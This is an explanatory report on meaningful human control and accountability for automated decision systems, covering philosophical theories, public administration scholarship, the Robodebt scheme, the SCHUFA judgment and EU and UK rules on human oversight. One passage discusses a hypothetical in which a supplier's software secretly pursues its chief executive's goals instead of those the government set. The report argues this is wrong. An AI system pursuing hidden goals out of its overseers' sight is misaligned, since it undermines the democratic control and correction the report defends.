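A motivating reason is one that moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts for or against an action whether or not anyone notices it. Suppose an official wants to meet a savings target, and the software stops payments to everyone who misses a letter. The software responds well to the official's motivating reason. But one claimant missed the letter because she was in hospital, and that is a normative reason to keep paying her even if the official never thinks of it.

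As Baum and colleagues report, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons. The idea of guidance control supports this view. People with an addiction may act on their own strong desires every time they take a drug, but they lack the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

But Veluwenkamp also pointed out that normative reasons create a new difficulty. Some moral theories, including most forms of consequentialism, hold that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If it is bad for a cyclist to die, then the driver, the engineer and the transport minister all have the same reason to prevent it. A car that avoids the cyclist responds to the reasons of all three, so we cannot tell from its response which of them controls it.

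Baum and colleagues reply that many of a person's reasons come from their roles. The head of the research group must keep manuscripts confidential as a member of her institution, and must make time for these students as their supervisor. An agent that responds to those reasons therefore responds to hers. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. Even in those cases, different roles can give people the same reasons. A hospital's doctors and the manager who buys its software all have a duty to protect patients, so a system that protects patients could be tracking the reasons of any of them.

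Veluwenkamp favours a simpler solution, in which tracing alone settles who is responsible and tracking settles only whether the system responds to the right reasons. This seems better, but it changes the verdict on the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. The weapon responds to what she wants and not to the strong reasons against the attack, so it fails the tracking condition and is not under meaningful human control. She is still plainly to blame, because tracing identifies her as responsible. On this reading, a person can be fully responsible for what a system does without the system being under meaningful human control, so the phrase no longer means simply the control that makes blame fair.

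### Can the person be far away?

The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks control over weapons requires much more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report his view that a human operator must always make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. This is close to Article 36's demand for a positive human action in every attack. A good argument for this requirement is that someone who decides just before an attack may notice things the planners did not foresee, such as a school bus turning into the road.

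Mark Roorda, who has written on NATO's targeting process, takes the opposite view. He argues that commanders who follow proper procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons will do what the commanders intend. If they send a weapon somewhere else, they are to blame for that choice. In either case, he says, someone is in control, although nobody approves the attack at the time.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with Roorda in principle, because they think a person can control something from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. An official procedure can require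 commanders to assess all this without making them able to do it. In practice, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven end up much closer to Asaro than their theory would suggest, because they conclude that a weapon built with 2018 technology that could decide for itself to attack in an unpredictable setting would not be under meaningful human control.

The tracing condition may be too permissive in another way. As worded, it requires a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it, but not one who can act on that understanding. An engineer might know exactly how a fraud detection system goes wrong and feel responsible for it, but have managers who ignore her warnings. She seems to satisfy the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can't have intended this, because they also write that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. But a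 designer who worked only from the definition could miss that requirement.

### Four properties to design for

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards. They illustrate these with two imaginary systems. One is a car that can drive a whole journey by itself but whose driver must stay alert. The other is hiring software that scores video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. An employer trained it on interviews with current staff and their annual evaluations, and neither the employer nor the candidates learn how it arrives at a score.

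The first property is an explicit statement of the moral and technical limits on where the system may operate. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to add what the system ought to do, just as a hammer ought to be used only on nails even though it can injure someone. For the hiring software, designers must weigh the employer's aim of reducing discrimination against the candidates' wish to decide how they present themselves, and they may conclude that nobody should use the software.

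People's understanding of the software and the task also needs to be compatible with how the software represents them and the task. If the driver believes the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is controlling the car. In hiring, the software's "teamwork" score may reflect something different from what the employer means by the word.

The third property addresses the problem of the ignored engineer by requiring that people have both the ability and the authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the authority to reject any of the software's recommendations but simply signs them all is not using their ability to judge. A driver whose car warns them at the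 last second still has authority over the car but no longer has the ability to avoid the crash.

Finally, there must be explicit links between what the software does and the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. An employer who sets the pass mark should know at the time that they are responsible for whom it excludes. If a good candidate is later rejected, an investigator should be able to find out who set the mark and who chose the training interviews. Organisations therefore have to record such decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the original tracing condition did.

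They consider all four properties necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. But a system could have all four and still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree, and they let people who know the particular setting decide how much is enough.

### Measuring control

Tracing is the easier of the two original conditions to check, because an investigator can ask who was involved, what they understood and what they could do. Calvert (2025) reports in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that he and colleagues had already developed a method for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control.

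Calvert's 2025 framework is meant for any autonomous system. It rests on nine principles and maps the people and organisations around a machine by their distance from it. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, manufacturers and those who train users, then regulators and the wider public. The map also shows how each group can improve control over time, with users learning from experience, manufacturers updating software and governments changing the rules. Calvert adds the principle of redundancy, which he finds missing from the earlier theory. It means having a backup in case control fails.

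He concedes that tracking is harder to capture. The framework can show whose reasons a system ought to respond to, but somebody still has to define those reasons for each system and check that it responds to them. Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), similarly argues that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. Suryana regards meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than a state that a car can finally reach.

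The definition of tracking does suggest a test: changing a reason and checking whether the behaviour changes. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes this for driving decisions made by vision-language models, AI models that work with both images and text. These models have no readable intermediate steps to compare with human reasons, so the test checks whether their decisions respond systematically to reasons people have stated. A tester might tell the model that the passenger is late for work, then that the passenger has a back injury, and compare the decisions. The test's weakness is that it covers only the reasons somebody thought to include, so it would have revealed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow only if a tester had thought of snow.

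Other researchers ask the people who use the system. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, sorts drivers' reasons into moral (such as obeying regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). If a driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes in a way that driver finds smooth. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a related 2025 study of 103 users identified specific failures, such as gaps between what drivers expected and what the car did, but gave no overall score. Such findings may be more useful to an engineer than a score, but would be less useful to a regulator setting a minimum standard.

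*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) combined questions with measurements of behaviour. In the study, 24 people each drove a simulator eight times with automated steering. On each of these drives, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In half of the drives, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time. In the other half, the driver could take over completely by applying enough force. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had felt in control and responsible, and whether the car had understood their intentions.

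The more the drivers and the automation pulled against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them, as George and colleagues had predicted. Drivers also reacted faster when they shared the wheel. But slower reactions went with higher ratings of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Drivers who felt in control may have seen no need to hurry.

George and colleagues present this as a trial of their method, not as a general finding about drivers, because it had only 24 participants, all from the research community around one Dutch university. The trial also shows how much a feeling of control can differ from tracking. The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so nothing a driver intended could change its target path.

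## Accountability as a relationship: what public administration adds

A manager who sets the rules for benefits software may understand them and know that others could blame her for the results. Even if an investigator traces a wrongful decision to her, she does not have to explain herself to the family that lost its payments unless somebody is entitled to question her and able to act on a bad answer. Scholars of public administration, who study how government agencies work, examined this relationship long before agencies used AI.

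### An actor, a forum and three phases

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a definition many researchers have since adopted. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist.

The process has three phases, which later writers call information, explanation and consequences. The actor first tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, why. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum reaches a judgement, which may lead to a penalty, a reward or a demand to put things right.

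Bovens argues that an actor is accountable only if it can face consequences, because otherwise it is only providing information. Some scholars disagree and think that reporting and debate are enough. For Bovens, the consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish anyone but can report to parliament, which can put pressure on a minister.

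By this definition, an agency that publishes its software's code is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the code and the agency does not have to answer questions about it. Accountability is also narrower than control. A minister can control an agency by giving it orders or cutting its budget, without asking it to justify what it did. Accountability concerns past conduct, although officials who expect questions may behave differently.

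Most public bodies answer to several forums. An agency that uses software to detect benefit fraud may have to defend its policy to parliament, the legality of a decision to a court and its spending to an auditor. Claimants' groups may demand an explanation too, and the agency's lawyers answer to their own professional body. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each forum wants different information and applies different standards.

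An organisation can satisfy one forum and ignore another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives the example of the World Bank, which two political scientists found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A software supplier can likewise meet every term of its contract with an agency but owe claimants no explanation. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, therefore want anyone calling for accountability to specify who must answer, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism.

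### Why democracies want it

Bovens finds three main reasons for wanting accountability. The first is democratic control. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials. At each step, those who delegate power need to know how others have used it. The second is preventing abuse of power, which requires courts and auditors strong enough to uncover and deter misconduct. The third is learning, since officials who must regularly explain their failures have a reason to find better ways of working.

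These aims can conflict. A court that strikes down a law may prevent an abuse of power while overruling an elected majority. Strict checks against corruption can make officials care more about procedure than results. An agency that disciplines staff whenever they wrongly overrule its software may teach them never to overrule it.

All three reasons depend on accountability having good effects. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, add a fourth that does not. They imagine a company that supplies a government with software for important decisions about citizens. The chief executive has better ethical and economic judgement than anyone in the government, and she makes the software follow her principles instead of those the government asked for. The government does not understand the software well enough to notice.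 Citizens end up better off than if the company had followed the government's instructions.

Loi and Spielkamp argue that something is still wrong even if the results are excellent, because the citizens no longer govern themselves. Like people under a kindly dictator, they live with a government whose aims were chosen by somebody they cannot question.

This argument is a reason for governments to know what goals their suppliers' systems pursue, not a reason to avoid buying software in general. Ministers have always relied on experts whose reasoning they could not follow, but a minister who takes an engineer's advice about a bridge has still decided to build a bridge. In the imagined case, the company changes the goal and nobody in government knows. If parliament had understood the chief executive's principles and voted for them, the same software would be much less objectionable.

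Accountability cannot determine what those aims should be. Lechterman argues that its main purpose is to check whether people have complied with standards, which society has to settle in some other way. Suppose people disagree about whether fraud-detection software must make the same number of mistakes about every ethnic group. A parliamentary committee can find out how many it makes about each, but this will not resolve the disagreement. Lechterman also thinks that demanding accounts can expose egregious wrongdoing even when people disagree about the finer points, and can help regulators write better standards.

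### Conscience or outside checks

In 1940 the political scientist Carl Friedrich argued that government had become too technical for elected politicians to supervise officials in detail, so the public would have to rely partly on officials' own sense of professional duty. He thought a responsible official would respond to public feeling and to the best technical knowledge, and that fellow experts would notice if the official ignored that knowledge.

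Herman Finer replied in 1941 that a sense of duty cannot replace having to answer to somebody else. Officials who decide for themselves what the public needs may be sincere but wrong, and Finer expected them to abuse their power sooner or later if nobody outside could correct and punish them. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as technically feasible.

The same disagreement appears in debates about AI. A company that asks the public to trust its engineers' code of ethics is relying on Friedrich's kind of responsibility, while a legislature that demands outside audits wants Finer's. AI makes both kinds harder to achieve. Politicians understand neural networks even less than they understood the technical questions of 1940, and the engineers who build the systems often work for private suppliers, where they don't answer to a minister and aren't trained in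 a public servant's duties.

Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick showed in 1987 that an agency can combine several kinds of accountability. They classified these kinds by whether the expectations come from inside or outside the agency and by how closely its staff are controlled.

| | Close control | Loose control |
|---|---|---|
| **From inside the agency** | Bureaucratic: a caseworker follows a supervisor's orders | Professional: managers defer to a specialist's judgement |
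| **From outside the agency** | Legal: a court or auditor enforces set rules | Political: the agency responds to voters, politicians and interest groups |

They used this scheme to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned the night before that the rubber seals might fail in cold weather. Romzek and Dubnick argued that NASA had originally relied on professional accountability, deferring to its engineers. Political and budget pressures had then pushed it towards political and bureaucratic accountability, which suited a risky technical task less well. The accident shows that an organisation can answer to more people and still stop listening to those who understand the danger, though one case cannot prove that deferring to engineers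 is safer in general.

### Too many people to blame

Even a powerful forum may not know whom to question. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Bovens adds that officials often continue practices whose origins nobody remembers, and that people who propose a new rule may leave before anyone puts it into effect.

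A forum can deal with this hierarchically, by holding the person at the top responsible for everything, as parliaments do when they demand a minister's resignation. This is quick and clear, but the minister may have had no way of knowing what a junior official did.

It can also hold every member of the organisation responsible, which Bovens thinks is fair only in special cases, such as a small cabinet that decides everything together. His example of the problem is a fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. It would be unjust to treat a statistician who only processed data the same way as a director who ordered staff to open secret accounts.

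Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what each contributed, knew and was free to do. This is the fairest approach, and medical tribunals take it when they examine a doctor's mistake. It is also the most demanding, because the forum has to reconstruct who did what. Courts often avoid having to do this by holding the organisation itself liable.

Loi and Spielkamp describe how software complicates the search. A public employee uses a program to rank job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post but give her little time and poor training, so she does not know that it is unsuitable for the post she is filling. If a rejected applicant asks her to explain, she can honestly say that the ranking seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. That answer is useless, because she does not know why the program ranked the applicants as it did or that she should not have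 used it. Her managers and the supplier could give a better answer, but they never have to if the applicant has no right to question them.

### How discretion moved to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) studies how computers gradually took over decisions about individual citizens in the Netherlands. One of its cases is the agency that awarded student grants, where officials originally had wide discretion to judge each case for themselves. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. Somebody decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

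The agency began to use computers in the mid-1960s, at first for things such as storing records and printing decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less and less to judge. By the early 1980s, they were still formally responsible for assessing every application, but they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they just pressed a button to accept them.

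A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail. From then on, staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and an official looked at an application only if the student objected. By 2002, students were increasingly entering the data themselves. Bovens and Zouridis call the agency at these successive stages a street-level, a screen-level and a system-level bureaucracy.

The system's designers still had to exercise discretion when they decided what vague terms in the law meant and how to turn them into calculations. For example, they interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects everyone, not just the people in one official's caseload. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that these designers are in effect making policy, and ask to whom they answer for it.

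The way officials used to decide cases is not a strong argument for going back. Software can ignore irrelevant details, such as whether a student can sew, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported them fully. Most of the errors in that research occurred where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that, from a constitutional point of view, the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three types of bureaucracy they describe. If they are right, keeping an official to approve the software's decisions may not be a safe compromise.

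Full automation has a different weakness: it cannot respond to circumstances its designers left out. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. A system introduced in 1990 led to cameras and fixed fines, and prosecutors lost this power.

Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament be able to check how designers have translated its laws into software, and that agencies publish their decision trees and checklists. They also want hardship clauses, which let citizens point out special circumstances or an obviously unjust result. But they accept that a large welfare state can no longer justify itself in each case, and hope that openness about how it builds its systems will make up for this.

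### Where AI breaks each phase

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, does not accept this when the stakes are high. She argues that an agency with the power to take away someone's freedom or welfare payments must be able to explain each decision to do so. She applies Bovens's three phases to systems that learn from data and advise an official who makes the final decision. The Dutch designers wrote rules that other people could read, but even the engineers of a machine-learning system often cannot say which facts led to a result.

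The information phase can fail for other reasons. A supplier may refuse to disclose how its system works because the method is a trade secret. Even if the supplier discloses the method, the system may combine too many factors for anyone to follow. The supplier of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, kept its code secret, so journalists at ProPublica had to compare the program's predictions with what defendants later did. They accused the program of bias against Black defendants, which the company disputed by appealing to a different standard of fairness.

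That dispute also illustrates a problem in the explanation phase. Researchers have shown that a risk score generally cannot meet both standards at once, so somebody has to choose between them. Busuioc considers this a political choice, but designers may make it without telling anyone, so judges who use the scores may not know there was a choice to justify.

Engineers have tried to explain opaque systems by building a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The simpler model may use different factors to reach similar results, so an official who relies on it could give a citizen a clear and plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The official would also have to explain how much the system's advice influenced their own judgement, which they may not know.

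The consequences phase depends on the other two, because people cannot challenge a decision effectively without knowing how it was made. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence of six years in prison and five years of extended supervision in a case where the trial judge had referred to a COMPAS score. The supplier had told neither the judge nor the defendant how it calculated the score. When such challenges fail, the agency also loses a chance to learn from its mistakes.

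Busuioc warns that in these conditions a human in the loop may become a "hollow check". She still holds managers responsible for buying systems that their staff can understand and explain, and staff who rely on a system responsible for knowing broadly how it works and how it might fail.

Above all, Busuioc recommends that public bodies use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, meaning models simple enough for a person to see how each factor affects the result. She cites studies in which models with two or three factors predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. In that case, the extra complexity seems not to have helped the courts. But these predictions used a few recorded facts, such as a person's age and previous convictions. The evidence is less relevant to medical scans or free text, where it is harder to build a model that is both accurate and easy to read.

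### Are officials any easier to understand?

Human officials can be opaque too. The student with the car may never have learned why the grant was refused, and nobody can look inside an official's head to check that the stated reason was the real one. Investigators can at least rerun software on the same case with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a judge. If we tolerate opaque people, it seems inconsistent to reject an opaque model that makes fewer mistakes. Loi and Spielkamp accept part of this argument. They say the problems they describe also arise without computers, and they doubt that opaque models make accountability impossible.

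But a forum can judge an official's reasons without knowing what the official was really thinking. A court asks for the reasons, compares them with the file and with other cases, and overturns the decision if they are bad. Giving a reason, unlike issuing a risk score alone, also commits the official to treating similar cases the same way. An official who refuses a student a grant because the student has a car must refuse other students with cars or explain the difference.

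Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that the debate has focused too narrowly on opacity, because accountability is a social practice made up of actors, forums and shared norms. A forum can ask an agency why it bought a system, how it tested the system and how often the results are wrong, even if nobody understands the system's internal calculations.

The answers may satisfy an auditor or a parliamentary committee, but they will not help a defendant show that her own score is wrong. Busuioc's case for interpretable models is therefore strongest when the forum is the person affected or a court hearing that person's appeal, and weaker when a fire department uses a model to choose which buildings to inspect first.

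### Robodebt

An agency can also avoid answering for a system that is easy to understand. Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. It used rule-based automation with no machine learning, and anyone could have done its central calculation by hand.

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax records that often showed only a total for the year. It divided this total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman is unemployed and receives benefits for the first half of the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a job for the second half, and reports all of this correctly. Her total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was unemployed, failed to report it, and been overpaid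 benefits that she now owes the government.

Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of this human check. Under the scheme, the government sent people letters asking them to explain the discrepancy, which sometimes meant finding payslips from years before. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, the government could use the averaged figure to calculate a debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2020 the government announced refunds for about 470,000 debts, and in 2021 the Federal Court said the government had made unlawful claims of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people.

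The missing information was mostly about the law. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that it was not consistent with the legislation. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the proposal went to Cabinet without this warning. It found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

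Several forums asked for an explanation. People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and in 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department that ran the scheme did not appeal against these rulings but continued to raise debts in the same way. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with similar debts had little chance of learning about them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but the royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. It also conceded that a debt it had claimed from a woman named Deanna Amato was unlawful.

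The consequences have been slow and uneven. A first class action ended in refunds and A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. Some of those still in government jobs were fined or demoted. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission referred to it. It reversed this decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how it had handled the matter.

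*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that blame and compensation require different information. This is why the Federal Court could approve compensation for Robodebt's victims without deciding how much each official had known. But taxpayers provided the money, so the payments did little to hold the scheme's designers to account.

Robodebt partly supports both Friedrich and Finer. The lawyers who advised against the scheme did their professional duty, but more senior people did not act on their advice. The outside checks that Finer wanted were in place, but the tribunal dealt with one debt at a time and the Ombudsman depended on what officials disclosed. A more interpretable model would not have helped. Claimants would have gained more from a letter that showed the calculation, a published tribunal ruling, or an official who had to look at the payslips before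 claiming a debt.

### Whom do people want to answer?

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public who should answer for AI-assisted decisions and to whom. They recruited 1,672 people through a Chinese survey platform and kept the 978 who passed attention and speed checks. Participants imagined they would soon receive a welfare subsidy. An AI system would calculate the amount, and staff at the local social security bureau would confirm it.

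The researchers varied who would have to answer for mistakes (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who would supervise them (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant judged three of the nine combinations. After each one, they rated on seven-point scales how much they accepted the decision, how much they trusted it and how fair they thought it was.

Participants trusted the decision most when the officials had to answer for it, by about 0.3 points more than when the developers did, and least when the AI system did. Trust was about 0.12 points higher when citizens were the supervisors than when political leaders were, and 0.18 points higher than when experts were. Wang and colleagues had expected trust to be highest with experts, and suggest that people in China may see experts as too close to the government. The ratings for acceptance and fairness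 were similar, except that participants did not think the decision significantly fairer when developers answered for it than when the AI system did.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are small. They point out that nothing went wrong in the story, and they expect people to care more about accountability after a real failure. The results may also differ in countries where people trust experts or politicians more.

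The preference for officials is understandable, since citizens meet them in person. But if Bovens and Zouridis are right, the official who confirms the amount may have had little influence over how the system calculates it. An agency that followed public opinion could end up sending claimants to someone who cannot explain the decision, while never requiring the designers who could explain it to do so.

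## How rules assign responsibility to particular people

An agency can follow a rule about human control without outsiders learning whom to question. Some rules require only that the agency have a certain role, such as a chief AI officer. Others require a natural person (the legal term for an individual human) to carry out a task, and a few also require a record of that person's name. Hardly any require the agency to give the name to the people affected by its decisions.

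Suppose a family challenges the end of its benefit payments. If the law requires only that a trained person oversee the software used to decide benefits, the agency can show that it had such a person without naming them. But if a log shows who approved the decision, a court can call that official to explain it.

### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, places its main duties on providers, which develop AI systems and sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text. The Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims, job applicants and people's creditworthiness.

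Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable an overseer to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
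- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The overseer must be able to do these things, but whether anyone does them depends largely on the deployer. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that Articles 14 and 26 therefore have to work together, although some lawyers read Article 14 as binding only developers. For example, staff can use a stop button only if the supplier has built one and the deployer allows them to press it.

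Neither article requires the deployer to record who the overseer was. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify them. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these settings. If lawmakers waive the check, the Act does not make clear whose names the logs must contain.

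Providers must declare that their system complies with the Act, and the person who signs the declaration must give their name and function. But the declaration must also state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility, so signing it does not make that person answerable for the system. Providers must also have a written framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. The Act has no equivalent rule for deployers, so an agency could comply with Article 26(2) without making any senior official responsible for the decision to buy the software.

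The family has a right to know that the agency used a high-risk system. Article 86 also gives it a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The family can complain to a regulator, but it has no right to learn who the overseer was.

### The postponed dates

None of these duties on overseers applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, hiring, credit and policing. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reason is that the technical standards and the national bodies that are to check compliance were late. According to A&O Shearman's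 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates.

A system already in use when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a benefits agency that installs software in 2027 may have until then to assign a qualified overseer.

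Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. Legislators did not postpone Article 86 itself, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

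Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on each result. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the EU considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the underlying data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

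The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information.

The judgment places the duty on the organisation that can answer questions about the score. This is also the right result for the family if an outside company scores its benefit claim and an official nearly always follows the score. But the court did not specify how often a lender must overrule scores before they stop being decisive, so a lender could keep staff who overrule a few and argue that the staff make the decisions.

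In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles the company applied to their data. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Again, the person learns which organisation is responsible and something about its reasons, but not who chose the factors or who would do a human review.

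Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed rewriting it in late 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the proposal because the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed on their position on the wider package in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes that position as the basis for negotiations with the other EU institutions. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations end.

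### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated in British law if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

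British organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI requires a human reviewer to take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and weigh all the available data and any other relevant factors. An official who approves a recommendation without seeing the file would fail this test, as would one who sees the file but is not allowed to disagree.

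The British approach gives agencies less reason than a prohibition would to pretend that an official makes a decision, because they may lawfully automate it. But a person might not review the case until after the payments have stopped, and then only if the family asks. British law, like the GDPR, does not require the organisation to identify the reviewer.

### Senior managers in finance

British financial regulation assigns responsibility to individual senior managers. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it hard to penalise individual bankers because responsibility was spread across committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016 and now covers most of the financial sector, requires a regulator to approve each person who holds a key senior role. The firm must give the regulator a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and larger firms must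 also provide a map showing how these responsibilities fit together.

The statement matters because a legal duty comes with it. A regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in a part of the business the manager was responsible for at the time, and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament planned to presume managers guilty unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. It abandoned the presumption in 2016, so the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take those steps.

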